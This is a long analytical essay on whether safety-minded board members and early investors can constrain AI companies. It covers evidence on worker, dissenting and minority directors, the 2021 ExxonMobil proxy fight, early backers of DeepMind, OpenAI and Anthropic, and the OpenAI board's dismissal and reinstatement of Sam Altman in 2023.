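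Blandhol and colleagues also show that a simple comparison would have been misleading. Employees who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in pay relative to former colleagues who moved to one without. But companies with worker directors tended to be larger and more unionised, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. A simple comparison of AI companies could mislead in the same way. If a company with safety-minded directors also runs more safety tests, that may be because its founders are the kind of people who would both appoint such directors and run more tests.

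*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reviews other evidence, some of it a little more encouraging. In 1991, Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees, which raised wages slightly and productivity by more. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their staff, and the result is closer to sharing information than to sharing power. Jäger and Schoefer suspect that this design matters. A safety-minded director could do similar good by raising a problem that management would want to fix anyway, such as a security hole. But the Finnish result gives little reason to think the director could do more when safety and profit conflict.

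Owners don't seem to mind worker directors much. If they did, companies would try to stay just below the size at which workers gain the right to board seats, and Jäger and Schoefer report no sign of this. Likewise, a management team that gladly offers a board seat to a safety researcher may not expect to give up much.

### When outsiders can see the dissent

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote and the reasons for any dissent. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected the 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Of these, 92% passed anyway. Every independent director dissented on 119 of the proposals. Only about 70 of the 859 failed, so roughly 50 or more of those 119 must have passed.

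The directors had little power over the board, but their dissent had consequences because it gave information to people outside the board who could act. In the week the dissent became public, news coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level, and over about three weeks its shares lost between 2.0% and 2.6% relative to the market. Banks lent the company less over the next year, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation.

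Some directors lost their seats for dissenting. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the directors who had gone along. Chinese rules limit independent directors to two terms, and those in their first term were less likely to dissent than those in their second on the same board, presumably because they could still be reappointed. Lawyers were the most likely to object and chief executives of other companies the least. Social ties to the company's leaders also made dissent rarer. Ma and Khanna, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors became more willing to object once the chair who had appointed them had left or was within 60 days of leaving.

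This helps in deciding whom to appoint. A safety-minded director should have a long single term, no old friends in management, and a reputation that does not depend on the company's goodwill. It is less useful for predicting what that director could achieve in the United States, where outsiders would not see the votes. *Dissenting Directors* (Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo, 2016) notes that most legal systems keep board discussions private, partly so that directors can speak freely. Dissent therefore tends to become visible only after a serious split.

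Resignation is the main exception. When a director leaves a listed American company because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, the company has to disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director has sent it on the subject. Unlisted companies have no such duty. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* finds that in China, dissent over financial reporting frequently precedes a resignation. But a resignation removes the person who was asking awkward questions, and an AI company's investors might care less about a disagreement over safety than Chinese shareholders did about a suspicious loan.

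### Minority directors with investors behind them

A 2005 Italian law requires every listed company to keep at least one board seat open to a candidate from shareholders unconnected to the controlling owner. Those shareholders must submit their own list of candidates, which at the largest companies requires holding no more than 0.5% of the shares. In 2018, 110 of 218 listed companies had such a director.

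De Masi and Zorzi's *Enhancing Board Monitoring Tasks* (2020) studied the largest listed Italian companies from 2008 to 2017 and found that boards with minority-elected directors did more to monitor management. The effect was stronger when institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, had elected the directors. Earlier research that the paper reviews links minority-elected directors to stricter rules on deals between a company and its insiders, better disclosure and more dissent. Companies with more minority-elected directors also paid larger dividends between 2005 and 2015, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *List Voting and the Role of Minority Shareholders at Controlled Companies* (2019).

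Some of this may be correlation, since investors might nominate directors mainly at companies that are already open to them. Still, the Italian directors have a better record than the German and Norwegian worker directors, often with fewer seats. Unlike the worker directors, they asked for things that every shareholder except the controlling one wants, such as dividends and fair dealing, and they had the help of an association of asset managers, which found and vetted candidates and organised the votes.

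An outside organisation like that could give a safety-minded director expertise and make their reappointment less dependent on management. The common interest is harder to copy, because many of an AI company's small shareholders would side with the founders in favour of a quick release.

### Three directors at ExxonMobil

Researchers who study women on boards have argued that three women can change a board in a way that one can't, because colleagues stop treating them as tokens. The same could well be true of safety-minded directors, but there is little evidence for it. Blandhol and colleagues cite a finding that gender quotas on boards did very little for women in business beyond those who got the seats. That is a weak test, because it concerns women's careers rather than the boards' decisions, and women directors don't necessarily agree with one another. In China, it was unusual for three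 or more directors to object together. Of the 859 disputed proposals, 597 had one dissenter, 136 had two and 91 had three.

A fight over the board of the oil company ExxonMobil is a more direct case. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, began campaigning for what Van Wert's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) calls major changes in the company's strategy and investment priorities. The fund owned about 0.02% of the shares, a stake that cost $35 million according to *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024). Its complaint was about both climate change and money. It argued that Exxon had performed badly and had no credible plan for making money as the world moved away from carbon. In January 2021 it nominated four directors.

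Exxon made some concessions before the vote. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, announced a new business to commercialise low-carbon technology, which many observers considered a half measure, Fortune reported. The company also talked to another investor, D.E. Shaw, and appointed three new directors of its own choosing to avert the contest, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (2021).

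On May 26, 2021, shareholders elected three of Engine No. 1's four candidates to ExxonMobil's 12-member board. CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* lists them as Gregory Goff, a former chief executive of a refining company; Kaisa Hietala, who had run the renewable products business of the Finnish refiner Neste; and Alexander Karsner, a strategist at Alphabet's innovation lab. The votes came from much bigger investors. *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (Stronski and Grossman, 2021) credits large mutual fund managers, public pension funds and the advisory firms that recommend how to vote. Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021) names BlackRock and State Street among the backers and says several years of uneven financial results had also helped.

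Two years later, opinions were mixed on what the three directors had achieved. Andrew Logan of the investor network Ceres told Sustainable Investor that they had made a real difference. He said that for 20 years Exxon had refused to set even a simple target for reducing emissions, and its board would not meet even its largest investors. In January 2022 the company adopted a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but the goal does not cover emissions from the fuel it sells.

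Exxon still expanded its oil business. According to the NYU Stern Center, the 2021 vote had seemed to rule out Woods's hopes of expanding in the Permian Basin, the big American shale oil region. But in May 2024 Exxon completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, one of the largest producers there, in a deal worth about $60 billion. Earlier that year it had sued two investors to keep a climate proposal off its ballot.

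We can't know what Exxon would have done without the three directors, but they can't have been responsible for the low-carbon business, because Exxon announced it before they arrived. The threat of losing a vote led Exxon to make that concession. Oil prices probably had more effect than the directors on what happened afterwards. Prices jumped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Exxon made about $56 billion that year. Investors who had supported the new directors because returns were poor no longer had that reason to push for change, and nine of the 12 directors had never been Engine No. 1's candidates.

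A safety campaign that relied on big funds would face the same difficulty once caution became expensive. At most frontier AI companies it could not begin, because founders, a foundation or a trust decides who joins the board. Of the six companies compared earlier, only Microsoft is open to a contest like Exxon's, and the campaigners would have to persuade investors that a safer Microsoft would be more profitable.

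## What did early safety-minded backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic get?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took money from people who feared what AI might do, and did so early on, when a company has the most reason to bargain with its backers. The backers who contributed the most money did not get the most power.

### DeepMind's promised ethics board

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), persuaded him during a four-hour meeting that AI threatened humanity. Tallinn later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He said his aim was "to displace money that doesn't care".

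One of those startups was DeepMind, which began in London in 2010. Tallinn sat on its board, and his fund invested in its second and third rounds, ending up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, so the stake would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million. It is hard to identify a DeepMind decision that he changed. A 1% stake does not normally let its owner block a sale, and this sale gave Google the final say over DeepMind.

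Google made one concession, a promise to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology, but Analytics India Magazine recounts that neither company would say who sat on it. A DeepMind safety board, probably the same one, met at SpaceX, where Elon Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard the company's plans as guests. Both men later helped to start OpenAI as a rival. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, in a passage that appears in *Book review*, that they used what they had heard to "double-cross" DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

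DeepMind's leaders later tried to regain some independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spinout and the kind of legal structure nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*, Hassabis told staff this on a video call and said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, sat on the board, but by then he worked for Google.

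DeepMind's founders had their best chance to secure independence before they sold the company in 2014, when they could have made the sale depend on a contract that named the ethics board's members and listed what the board could block. By 2021 Alphabet owned the company and paid its bills, so the founders had little to offer in exchange for independence, and their main remaining threat was to resign.

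### Musk's bid for control of OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because he feared that Hassabis would use advanced AI to become a dictator. That November, Sam Altman emailed him a plan for a nonprofit with Musk, Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to release, so the selection may favor its side, but the emails include Musk's demands in his own words.

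By 2017 Musk was giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter, its lawyer William Savitt told the jury at trial in April 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that going from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 would cost $17 million to $18 million over the next year, slightly less than the $20 million a year Musk was donating.

That summer Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise more money. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of it. He also wanted to be chief executive. In an email that September he proposed to choose four directors, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, would each have one seat. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board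 to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, which would cut his share of the votes from 57% to 33% and then to 25%.

Musk gave the same explanation in court. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports his testimony that he wanted four of seven board seats at first and expected later growth to dilute his control. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* gives four of 12. The two figures are compatible because the email describes a board that starts at seven and grows.

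However, the email also contained a rule that would have let Musk stop the dilution. The board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, where he would have had a majority. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but doing so would have preserved Musk's majority.

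Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms. On September 20 they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. They added that he had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. A trial exhibit quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* supports their account. In that email, Zilis told Musk that the prospect of his "absolute control" was their big sticking point. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman testified that when the founders discussed who would inherit this control, Musk said he might pass it to his children.

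Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman not to worry because they could always leave. They replied that the option to leave would stop protecting them once OpenAI was close to AGI, since the company would by then matter much more than any individual. Their reply is a good objection to relying on staff to restrain an AI company. Staff can do the most about who controls the company early on, when the question seems least urgent. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had almost missed their own chance because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years.

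Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". The threat failed. In December 2018 Altman told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively.

In January 2018 Musk suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there. He also warned that he would publicly distance himself from OpenAI unless he became much more involved, because he would not accept a situation where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". Few backers have so plainly described the risk of lending a company legitimacy without gaining influence. He resigned as co-chair in February.

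Musk's donations were very important in getting OpenAI started, but they did not let him dictate what it became. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* stresses that Musk had agreed to a for-profit in 2017. If so, his departure probably affected who would control the new company more than whether it would exist. But in January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk by email that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, so if Musk had stayed and kept funding it, he might at least have delayed the change.

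### Open Philanthropy's $30 million board seat

In March 2017, a few months before those talks, Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board, and he and another director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it chose.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it wanted a relationship with OpenAI more than the research its money would fund. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading organisations trying to build transformative AI, and that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It expected closeness to OpenAI to help it understand the field, get to know top researchers and make safety work more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research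 on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Those are modest aims for $30 million. They did not include a veto over releases, a fixed budget for safety or a right to name Karnofsky's successor. Open Philanthropy may not have been in a position to ask for much. OpenAI had approached it first, about funding for safety research, but OpenAI had other large donors, and Musk was giving twice as much a year. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, an anonymous commenter says Altman would have been glad to have Open Philanthropy but was relaxed about a refusal, and was not selling a seat to close a deal.

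Critics were more suspicious of the fact that OpenAI didn't need the money. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI must have wanted something else, and that the obvious candidate was approval. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so everyone who followed the field could see that a leading funder of safety work backed OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had hoped the partnership would lend legitimacy to safety research, while Hoffman thought it was lending legitimacy to OpenAI. Both could easily be true, but the second meant helping an organization that was building the technology Open Philanthropy worried about.

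The grant page, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication, also disclosed close personal ties. Open Philanthropy said that its view of which AI organisations mattered most rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and at least two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made Karnofsky an odd choice to challenge OpenAI's management. They don't show that the advice was wrong, and OpenAI did turn out to be extraordinarily important.

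Open Philanthropy sensibly planned to judge the partnership by whether it had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. The anonymous commenter answers this only in part, saying that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter adds that it is hard to prove anyone's influence on a board and that legal limits may prevent people from saying more. Those points are fair, but the comment describes good advocacy in general terms and doesn't identify a decision that changed.

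Karnofsky has since defended the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He accepts that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He also acknowledges that some people think OpenAI has done net harm for this reason. The grant probably did little to speed up AI progress. By the end of 2018 Musk was telling OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year to stay relevant, and $10 million is 1% of even one billion.

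### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic with several colleagues. In May 2021 Tallinn led its $124 million Series A. According to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021), the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was thrilled to have investors who supported its mission.

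Tallinn had doubts from the beginning. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. He later said that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a higher valuation, but chose investors like him to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. If he is right, the founders may have accepted a lower valuation to get backers who would leave them alone. This may have been good for safety while the founders were cautious, but investors chosen because they would not interfere were not buying much control.

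Tallinn did not take a board seat himself. He argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser got the seat. By early 2024 the board had four members: Muehlhauser, the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Amodeis needed a third vote to pass anything, so Muehlhauser and Razavi could have blocked them by voting together, which is more power than most minority directors have.

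Muehlhauser was less independent than his CV suggests. By then, the president of the company he was supervising, Daniela Amodei, had married Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy and one of Muehlhauser's bosses. In China, social ties to a company's leaders made directors less likely to dissent. It is unknown whether such ties influenced Muehlhauser, but a backer looking for a tough overseer would normally choose someone without them.

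The most promising sign of influence is Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude. Tallinn said the company could have released it much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. Waiting probably lost it customers and publicity. But the founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected safety, so they may well have waited without any prompting from Tallinn or Muehlhauser.

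In 2023 Anthropic turned Tallinn down by not signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised the letter. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company never signed petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, but he concluded that his strategy of steering companies through investment had failed. He said he was "not sure if they should be" dealing with such dangerous technology, or if anyone should. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train a model.

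Muehlhauser left the board in 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, Anthropic said in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. The same post announced that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, had chosen Kreps, the chief executive of a software company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, guessed that the trust's next choice would replace Muehlhauser. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, with Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan serving alongside the Amodeis and Razavi. None of the four came from an AI safety organisation. Tallinn may have had a say in filling one seat in 2021, but the trustees now choose these directors.

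### Half a billion dollars without a vote

The largest of these early investments came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as a major risk. Within about a year of Tallinn's round, FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million through a subsidiary, according to Unchained. The shares carried no votes, so FTX had less say over the company than Tallinn did, even though it paid four times as much as all the Series A investors combined.

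FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the people winding it up had to get as much money as they could for its creditors. In 2024 they agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, which valued the whole stake at about $1.3 billion. More than half of the shares went to an investment company associated with Mubadala, a fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity bought some of the rest.

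Nobody in this sale had a duty to find a buyer who cared about AI safety. If the shares had carried votes, a bankruptcy estate would have held those votes for more than a year and might then have sold them to the highest bidder. Making the shares non-voting kept Bankman-Fried from influencing Anthropic and also protected the company from his creditors. A safety-minded investor who holds ordinary voting shares should think about who will own them after a bankruptcy, a divorce or a death.

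### Did a board seat buy information or decisions?

| Backer and company | Paid | When | Votes or seat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, DeepMind | About 1% stake; price not public | Before 2014 | Board role | Sale to Google; no decision traceable to him (Semafor) |
| Musk, OpenAI | $5 million a quarter in 2017 | 2015 to 2017 | Co-chair | Founders refused him control; he left (OpenAI) |
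| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | $30 million over three years | 2017 | One seat | Regular advocacy for safety; no named decision (Open Philanthropy) |
| Tallinn and others, Anthropic | $124 million | 2021 | A say in one director | Claude delayed, cause unclear; pause letter unsigned (Semafor) |
| FTX, Anthropic | $500 million | 2021 to 2022 | None | Bankruptcy estate sold most of the stake (Unchained) |

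Defenders of these deals can argue that the deals gave backers early information and a say in choosing later directors, even if they changed few decisions at the time. The backers certainly got information: in June 2017 Sutskever began sending Musk regular updates on OpenAI's experiments, chip needs and unfinished projects, and Karnofsky planned to be in the office every week. But a trusted person could learn a lot without paying. Tallinn met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI and never put money into it, and Karnofsky lived with two of its researchers. Musk and Hoffman needed only an invitation to DeepMind's safety meeting, and what they learned there contributed to the founding of a rival, a bigger effect than any of the board seats can be shown to have had.

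The evidence that these backers influenced who succeeded them is more mixed. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023, she and three other directors voted to dismiss Altman. If Karnofsky's seat helped her get hers, the 2017 grant had its most dramatic effect after the money had run out, but a shared employer does not prove that he picked her. At Anthropic, Tallinn's preferred candidate served for about three years, and Tallinn had no evident role in choosing later directors. None of these backers is known to have had a lasting right to fill a seat. They relied on founders being willing to listen, and the founders no longer needed to once they had other sources of money.

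## Why did OpenAI's board majority fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

Unlike those early backers, four of OpenAI's directors could outvote the people running the company, and on November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

The directors had about as much legal power as a board can have. They ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that only the directors could elect or remove one another, and that they appear to have been obligated only to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AGI that benefits humanity. OpenAI advised every investor to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but had no seat on the board.

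### Four votes out of six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left by the end of the summer. Altman remained, along with Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three members, who did not work at the company, were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley of the research organisation RAND.

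When the board shrank from nine members to six, the majority needed to dismiss Altman fell from five votes to four. Since Altman and Brockman would presumably oppose a dismissal, all four other directors had to support it. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

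This majority was fragile, because the November vote would have tied if an ally of Altman's had replaced either D'Angelo or Toner. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Toner's testimony that Altman proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave over a conflict of interest. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. That October, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman clashed with her over it, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her.

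The board was also deadlocked over new members. It considered four AI safety researchers (Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra). Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with backgrounds in commercial startups.

### Five days in November

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He testified that he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

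The board majority told Altman he was fired by video call at noon on Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. They announced publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before everyone else.

Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to reverse its decision. OpenAI's senior managers did too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director (Toner, according to Sutskever's deposition) answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

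Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and had rehired him, according to text messages between the two. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

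On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures and Field more than 750, probably because people kept adding their names. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. That morning Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the board to resign.

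The directors could still bargain, because nobody else had the right to appoint their successors. The deal announced on November 22 made Altman chief executive again but initially kept him and Brockman off the board. Altman also agreed to an investigation into what had happened. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the crisis, and McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

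### Was safety the reason?

McCauley's deposition gives the fullest list of causes. She agreed that six incidents had contributed, and four of them involved safety oversight:

- Altman's delays over adding a safety expert to the board
- his statement that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had not gone through joint safety review
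- his statement that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need such a review

The other two were that he had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, and that he had falsely claimed McCauley had said Toner should leave.

Other participants put less emphasis on safety. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Murati said her concerns were "completely management related". Shear wrote during the crisis that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Altman denied in court that he was dishonest.

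The law firm WilmerHale conducted an independent review of Altman's firing and reported to the new board in March 2024. It blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out safety concerns, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

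These accounts conflict less than they seem. Several directors said they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. Directors who get false information about safety reviews cannot supervise safety, even if they have no objection to the product itself. No director has testified that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The dismissal was therefore partly about safety oversight, though not about stopping a launch.

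### Staff had shares to sell

OpenAI's rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial interest in the company, so that the board would not be tempted to put profit first, but this limit did not apply to staff. In November 2023 many of them were waiting for a sale of employee shares, led by Thrive, that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion. A prolonged crisis could have cancelled the sale or cut the price. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

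In texts from that weekend, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that compensating employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if Sutskever's vested shares were included. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though the holdings were surely very uneven.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large stake in a company's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders to protect their missions, but left themselves open to pressure from staff and business partners who also wanted profit. Engineers have leverage because a company can't train models without them, whereas directors can ignore shareholders who have no vote.

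Employees probably had motives besides money. Many liked Altman, and in their letter they complained that the board had jeopardised their work by the way it acted. Staying silent would also have been uncomfortable while colleagues were posting hearts online in support of Altman.

Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to separate these motives. He was the only one of the four known to have had a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $4 billion, and the only one to change sides publicly. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity and that he switched because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Saving the company would also protect his wealth, so his choice is weak evidence of which mattered more to him.

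### Microsoft could rebuild OpenAI without its board

Microsoft quickly gave OpenAI employees who threatened to quit a single place to go. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal the company had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft put the cost at nearly $25 billion.

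If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, Microsoft could have continued the same work in a company where the nonprofit had no authority. It already had most of the other resources it needed. Microsoft ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models, and had committed up to $13 billion. Semafor reported at the time that only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion had reached OpenAI, with much of the rest due as computing power. According to a filing by Elon Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, a 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI had developed or would develop during the agreement's term, except AGI.

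Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, as California Insider reports. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI at 10 if the staff stayed under a new chief executive, at 6 if Altman returned alongside some new directors, and at 2 if the staff moved to Microsoft. If *p* was the chance that the staff would really leave, standing firm was worth

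10 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*

This is greater than 6 only if *p* is below one half. Without Microsoft's offer, the staff would have scattered, and directors who feared that AI was advancing too fast might have valued that outcome at 6 as well. Standing firm would then have been at least as good as giving in, whatever the staff did. The directors could credibly threaten to let OpenAI be destroyed only as long as its destruction would have interrupted the staff's work.

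Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Microsoft had reason to avoid finding out, since hiring them all would have been extremely expensive. But Courthouse News reports that Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Reinstating Altman would have achieved that for much less money.

Microsoft had considerable influence during the crisis without a board observer, and it came out with the right to appoint one, who could attend meetings but not vote. It presumably wanted the seat mainly to get earlier warning, since it had received only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators in several countries were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary.

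### The directors kept their evidence secret

OpenAI's board had depended on management for information long before the dismissal. Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she testified this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. D'Angelo discovered only after a conversation at a dinner that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, although Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company.

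When the directors went around Altman, they came to depend on another manager, Murati, who supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several other people, but Sutskever did not know of any director who had. He had relied on Murati's account of what Kwon thought about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and never asked Kwon. Sutskever later said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge was in such matters.

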